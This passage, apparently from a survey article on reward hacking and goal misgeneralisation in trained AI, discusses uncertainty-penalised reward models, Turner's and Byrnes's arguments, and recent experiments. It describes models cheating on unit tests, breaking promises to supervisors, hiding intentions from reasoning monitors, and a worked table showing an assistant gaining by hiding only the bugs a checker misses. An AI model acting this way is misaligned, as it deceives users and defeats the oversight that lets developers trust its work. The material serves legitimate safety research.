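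A version of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained this way won 56.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a chatbot benchmark that adjusts for the length of answers, compared with 41.9% for a version trained on a single score. Another language model did the judging, so the result is only indirect evidence about what people want.

### Penalising uncertainty

Developers can also train several reward models and distrust answers on which they disagree. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) lists three ways to combine the scores: take the average, take the minimum, or subtract a multiple of the variance from the average. It proposes replacing them with one reward model that predicts a range of possible rewards. Here are made-up scores from three models for two of the answers in Gans's example:

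| Answer | Scores | Average | Minimum | Average minus variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.61, 0.62, 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Showy | 0.40, 0.62, 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The showy answer wins on the average but loses under both cautious rules. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) combines the minimum with a KL penalty in Direct Preference Optimization, which trains language models on comparisons without a separate reward model.

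Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides an action's estimated value $\mu$ by a number that grows with uncertainty:

$$\frac{\mu}{1+\lambda(\alpha\sigma_m+\beta\sigma_h)}$$

Here $\sigma_m$ is the disagreement among the agent's own value estimates, $\sigma_h$ is the disagreement among human raters, and $\lambda$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ set how much each counts. In a grid world with traps that gave a tempting but false reward, this method cut visits to the traps from about 4,290 to 274 over the last 100 episodes. In a separate test, the average true return rose from −19.8 to −4.0, so the agent avoided most but not all of the harm.

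The human disagreement came from three simulated raters, one of whom gave erratic ratings specifically to the traps, so the test setup marked the dangerous squares as uncertain. Still, the agent's own uncertainty accounted for much of the reduction in trap entries. The agent entered traps 16.2 times on average with no discounting for uncertainty, 4 times when it discounted only for its own uncertainty, and about 0 times when it also discounted for the raters' disagreement.

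The formula can also favour uncertain actions when values are negative. With $\lambda = 5$, $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$ and both disagreements equal to 1, an action with an estimated value of −10 scores about −1.7, which ranks it above an action that is certain to be worth −5. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty, as the variance rule does, avoids this problem.

A penalty for uncertainty limits the optimisation without adding any information about what the person wants. It works only if the estimates are uncertain where they are wrong, which Singha states as an assumption. Reward models trained on similar data can make the same mistake. If convincing explanations fooled most of the users who supplied the ratings, every reward model will score the hidden bug highly, and the penalty will not apply because the models agree. In the RLHF test of the robust method, using several reward models improved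 only slightly on the starting policy.

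## Whether a trained AI pursues the target it was trained on

Correcting a reward function changes what training reinforces, but the trained AI may still not pursue what the corrected function measures. Formal designs for value learning leave out this problem because they define an agent as something that maximises a stated objective. Developers train a chatbot by adjusting billions of parameters until its outputs score well, not by installing an objective, and many different goals could produce those outputs.

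### Reward as a source of habits

The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning doesn't usually produce agents that want reward. When a reward arrives, the algorithm makes the decisions that led to it more likely in similar situations. Turner compares reward to a chisel that carves habits of thought into the network.

Suppose a person trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts trash in a bin. The robot is processing information about trash when the rewards arrive, so training strengthens its habits of recognising trash and carrying it to the bin. Later the robot learns that the button changes its parameters. Pressing the button itself would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and neglects trash, so if it cares about trash, it has a reason not to press the button.

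Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without reward. Some theorems prove that learning converges on the policy with the most reward, but they assume more exploration than any agent in the real world could survive. People aren't compelled to cross the world for cocaine just because it would be very rewarding. Turner also rejects the argument that training must produce reward optimisers because it selects for high reward. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, but most people don't make that their main goal. If putting away trash always earns reward, selection favours an agent that cares about putting away trash as much as one that cares about reward.

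On this view, much of the work on wireheading addresses the wrong problem, because most trained agents would never acquire a motive to wirehead. An observation-utility agent lacks that motive because it judges plans by its present utility function. Turner advises developers to ask which rewards would build good habits instead of looking for an objective that is safe to maximise.

In 2023 Turner added that the essay concerns methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly without a model of the world. The objection applies less to software that searches through plans and scores them with an explicit utility function, but it does apply to most of the training that makes chatbots helpful.

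### Whether feedback can rule out the wrong motive

Demski agreed with Turner that reinforcement learners don't, by definition, seek control of their reward, but he worried that feedback can never select against one that does. For example, a person might press a button to reward two equally skilled robots for putting away trash. One robot tries to put away the trash, and the other tries to get the button pressed. If the person sometimes presses the button by mistake, the second robot can learn to exploit the mistakes and earn more. If the person never errs, the two earn the same. No pattern of rewards favours the first robot, because an accurate model of the feedback process always predicts feedback at least as well as any alternative.

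Turner answered that the timing of rewards may matter more than their content. An agent might come to value diamonds before it knows anything about its training. By the time it learned about reward, its existing values would already produce well-rewarded behaviour, so training would do little to strengthen a new motive. Demski doubted this, with low confidence, because some theory of large neural networks suggests that all the candidate motives are present from the start, so the order of the evidence makes little difference. Turner replied with an extreme case in which an agent that values diamonds sets its own learning rate to zero, so that no later reward can change it.

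Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether the order in which agents are trained on different goals affects their final preferences. They trained agents, each a small network, to reach a coloured shape in a maze, then retrained most of them to reach a different one. They then placed pairs of objects in new mazes and recorded which object each agent reached first. Across 108 agents, preferences from the first stage persisted after the second. When the two goals shared a feature, such as a colour, the agents valued that feature more and learned to value the new feature less. Reversing the two stages could change an agent's final preferences considerably.

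This supports Turner's general point, but the agents had no concept of reward that could compete with their tendency to seek red crosses. Language models are trained on text about rewards and graders before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has since accepted that this makes reward-seeking more likely than acknowledged in the 2022 essay, because training can reinforce a model's existing thoughts about reward.

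Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) also found, in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, that values taught early gave a language model only limited protection. They first trained gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to follow a written constitution that forbids gaming an evaluation. Then they trained it in coding environments that reward cheating. In the test tasks, the unit tests contradicted the instructions, so a program could pass only by cheating.

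Without the constitution, the model's cheating rate on one set of these tasks rose from 3% to 38%. The models trained on the constitution also learned to cheat, and rewarding them during the coding training for following it didn't reduce the cheating. They still cheated less than the ordinary model on short writing tasks unlike the coding environments. The early training therefore had a lasting effect, but it didn't prevent cheating where later training directly rewarded it.

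### Rewards that depend only on behaviour

Byrnes thinks later rewards will often oppose honesty, even when developers try to reward it. In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025), Byrnes calls a reward function *behaviorist* if it depends only on an AI's visible behaviour and the state of the world. Almost every reward function in use is behaviorist, including RLHF reward models. Under such a function, a penalty for lying is in effect a penalty for getting caught lying, so Byrnes expects the AI to learn to avoid getting caught.

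This could happen with the coding assistant. Fixing a bug earns a rating of 0.7, and hiding it earns 0.9 if nobody notices. Suppose developers add a checker that catches 95% of hidden bugs and rates those answers zero.

| Policy | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Always hide the bug | 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045 |
| Always fix the bug | 0.70 |
| Hide only the bugs the checker will miss | 0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.71 |

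With a checker in place, hiding bugs indiscriminately works very badly, but an assistant that can predict the checker's mistakes still does best by hiding some bugs. A better checker reduces this advantage but does not reverse it. When the checker catches 99% of hidden bugs, selective hiding earns 0.702.

Developers could set traps that seem to let an AI cheat unobserved, and punish it for cheating. Byrnes thinks this would teach the AI to recognise traps. A prisoner whom guards have caught escaping several times still wants to leave, and would probably walk out if the guards were gone and the door was open. Byrnes also doesn't expect an AI to settle on "follow the rules" because it is simpler than "follow the rules unless nobody will notice". Game-playing agents already learn rules with exceptions, such as avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man except when they turn blue.

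Byrnes concedes that the argument isn't conclusive, because training doesn't always find the policy with the most reward. For example, an assistant that never tries selective hiding won't learn it. He applies the argument mainly to future AI that gets most of its ability from reinforcement learning. Today's language models get most of their ability from predicting human text, and RLHF changes them relatively little. He is more worried about training on automatically checked tasks, which has already produced models that lie and cheat.

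The alternative is a reward function that also depends on the AI's thoughts. It could penalise the assistant for planning to hide a bug, even if the plan would have fooled everyone. Byrnes believes human social instincts, including his proposed Sympathy Reward, work roughly this way. But such a reward doesn't guarantee a good motive. Curiosity rewards also depend on an agent's internal state, and he thinks they make alignment harder. He also admits he hasn't fully explained how his pessimistic argument fails for rewards of this kind.

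An AI could also learn to game a reading of its motives. Khursheed and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues that monitored the reasoning models write out before they act. This monitor caught far more cheating than one that checked only actions, but when the researchers trained models against it, the models learned to hide their intentions. Developers might instead read a network's internal activity, which can contain more information than the written reasoning. Training against that reading would still reward any change that improves the reading without improving the motive, so developers would need a reading that is harder for training to change than the motive itself.

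### Whether language models seek reward

There is now direct evidence that some language models act on what they believe the grader wants. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied models' reasoning about how a task is graded or supervised. They reported on the company's research blog that such reasoning increased during part of the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In a reply to a critic, quoted in *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, the researchers said that successful reward hacking remained very rare during that period and that reasoning about grading isn't harmful in itself.

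Written reasoning is ambiguous evidence of a motive. A model may mention the grader without acting on the thought, or act on it without mentioning it. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed what models believed and measured how their behaviour changed. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, which stated that the grader prefers one coding style and users prefer another. A second copy read documents that reversed the two preferences. If $R$ is the rate at which a copy uses style $f$, the measure is

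$$R(\text{grader wants } f,\ \text{users don't}) - R(\text{users want } f,\ \text{grader doesn't})$$

A positive result means that the model does what the grader rewards even when users want something else. The conflict matters because a helpful model might otherwise assume that users want whatever the grader rewards.

The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement-learning run for o3, all without safety training. As training progressed, the models increasingly sided with the grader over users, OpenAI's leadership and European law across 14 coding tests. Their preferences among the other three changed much less.

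In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and was then given a task it could finish only by using that tool. In the documents, the grader and OpenAI's leadership differed on whether honesty or finishing the task matters more.

| Checkpoint | Promises broken when the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken when the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
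| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

After reading the documents, the late checkpoint still broke its promise at close to its earlier rate of 87%. In one transcript, it recalled that leadership regards any broken commitment as a failure, then noted that the grader would run the unit tests, and it broke the promise. A second honesty test, about falsifying reports, showed the same pattern.

The method also detected the effects of training on cheating. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained a version of gpt-oss-120b that passed coding tasks by editing the tests. On short Python problems, this version shifted toward the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary model. For a version of Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the shift rose only from 2 to 15 points. The invented documents never mentioned editing tests, so the models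 had probably learned something broader than how to edit tests.

These results have limits. The rise during training comes from one run, and fine-tuning on false documents could change a model in other ways. When the researchers checked the method on models they had trained to please a particular party, it usually identified the right party, but three of four tests wrongly showed a model trained to please users leaning slightly toward the grader. The released version of o3 may also be less inclined to seek reward than the training checkpoints. It scored lower than they did in a related test, according to a discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, possibly because of later safety training.

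None of this meets Turner's definition of a reward optimiser, because the models didn't abandon their tasks for a higher reward. Turner also points out that in an earlier Anthropic experiment, a model trained on milder kinds of cheating almost never rewrote its own reward function. But the newer results count against the broader hope that thoughts about reward will stay marginal. Højmark and colleagues also describe Anthropic's finding that weakening the representation of the grader inside Claude Fable 5 changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward, which means the model was using that representation to earn reward.

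### Learning to cheat from honest answers

Accurate rewards can fail to prevent such habits, as Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) found in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels*. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems that each included one incorrect test. A system prompt told it to pass the tests even if it had to write a special case for the incorrect one, and it did so 28% of the time. The researchers kept only solutions that didn't cheat, checking them with another model and by hand. They then removed the system prompt and trained GPT-4o-mini on the remaining 146 examples.

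The trained model cheated more than before on new problems of the same kind, although every answer it had learned from was honest. When the researchers left the system prompt in during training, the same answers made it cheat less. The reasoning that came with the answers seems to explain the difference. Half of the examples mentioned the tests, and 32% stated an intention to pass them. Because the prompt that accounted for these thoughts was missing during training, the model learned to have them without it.

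The effect depended on how often the model cheated before training. Training on the same examples made GPT-4o cheat more, but it reduced cheating in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had already cheated often. Even in those two models, removing the prompt led to more cheating than keeping it. The researchers tested only this coding task and a multiple-choice version of it. They think this effect is almost certainly not why commercial models cheat, since developers don't normally remove a prompt that encouraged cheating.

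*Confusion around the term reward hacking* (2026) distinguishes two failures that people often call by the same name: exploiting a faulty reward during training, and cheating on a task as the user has described it. In this experiment, cheating on the task occurred without any exploitation of a faulty reward during training. Lu Wang and colleagues (2026) studied cheating in Countdown-Code, an environment where a model can solve a mathematics problem or tamper with the program that checks its answer. They found that even a small share of tampering examples in the fine-tuning data taught models to tamper.

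Højmark and colleagues cite 2025 research by MacDiarmid and others at Anthropic, which found that rewarding a model for unintended behaviour can make it misaligned more generally. A partial remedy, called inoculation prompting, is to tell the model during training that such behaviour is allowed. The reward is still faulty, but the model no longer has to act against its instructions to earn it. Models trained this way can still generalise badly.

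### When reward-seeking has an advantage

*Physics of RL* (2026) uses a toy mathematical model to ask when training should favour thoughts about reward over habits that serve a single task. Let $p$ be how often an AI reasons about reward, $x$ its success rate when it does, and $y$ its success rate when it doesn't. Its average reward is

$$p\,x + (1-p)\,y$$

Training makes reward-seeking more common as long as it works better than the AI's ordinary habits. Those habits also improve with practice, and once they work just as well, training stops making reward-seeking more common. With a single task, the habits may catch up before reward-seeking becomes common.

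Training on a wider variety of tasks can favor reward-seeking. Asking what the grader wants can help with mazes, sonnets and programs, so each kind of task reinforces this habit for the others, whereas skill at mazes does little for sonnets. In simulations, reward-seeking could start out very rare and still dominate if there were enough different tasks. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplied the number of tasks required by about the same factor.

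The result assumes that reasoning about reward helps on average and carries over to new tasks at least as well as ordinary skills do. That is plausible for coding problems with hidden tests, but ordinary skills such as arithmetic also carry over to many tasks, without involving reward. The model hasn't yet been compared with real training runs. Its prediction fits the o3 results, but other explanations would fit them too.

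Even if training does favour some general motive, it may not be a desire for reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) describes several motives that could earn equally high scores:

- A reward-seeker wants a high reward for the whole current task.
- A return-seeker wants each action to be followed by high rewards, and doesn't care about its other actions.
- An influence-seeker wants developers to keep and deploy it, even if that means giving up reward now.
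- A schemer wants something else in the long run and performs well in order to get it.

Developers could test for reward-seekers by truthfully offering an AI control over its own reward in a sealed environment. A reward-seeker that believes the offer should accept, while an influence-seeker should refuse because accepting would reveal a motive that developers would want to remove. If developers kept training until no model accepted, they might end up with influence-seekers or with reward-seekers that no longer believe such offers. This argument is based on incentives, not experiments, but it is a good reason not to train on the tests used to detect bad motives.

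### Faithful signals and faithful systems

An AI can be trained on an accurate measure of what people want and still pursue something else. For example, two coding assistants could be trained on tests that catch every bug, with one aiming to make programs work and the other aiming to make tests pass. They would write the same code in training, so no reward could distinguish them. If a user then asked each to repair an old program with hardly any tests, the first would fix the bug, while the second might hide it. If every program came with perfect tests, an assistant that aimed only to pass them would be good enough.

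A perfectly accurate reward may not be necessary either. If Turner is right, rewards with some errors can still build an honest habit if the AI forms it before learning to exploit the errors. Inoculation prompting also suggests that how a model understands a faulty reward affects what it learns. But nobody has shown how to produce such habits reliably in a capable model, and the experiments with gpt-oss-20b show how easily later rewards can override them. Errors that an AI can find and exploit remain dangerous, so developers still have good reason to make rewards accurate.

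An AI with no interest in reward could still want the wrong thing. In a comment on *Physics of RL*, Byrnes returns to the example of an AI that is rewarded based on a user's heart rate, sleep and steps. It might seize control of the reward signal, or it might ignore the signal and force the user to exercise because it has come to value step counts. Turner's objection is a reason to think the first outcome is less likely, but it doesn't apply to the second.

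Designs that choose actions by applying an explicit objective are less exposed to the risk of pursuing something other than their training target. When a chatbot's motives are spread through a trained network, developers have to find out separately what it pursues. One way is to change its beliefs about the grader, which can reveal a difference between its goal and the training target that even an accurate training reward would miss.
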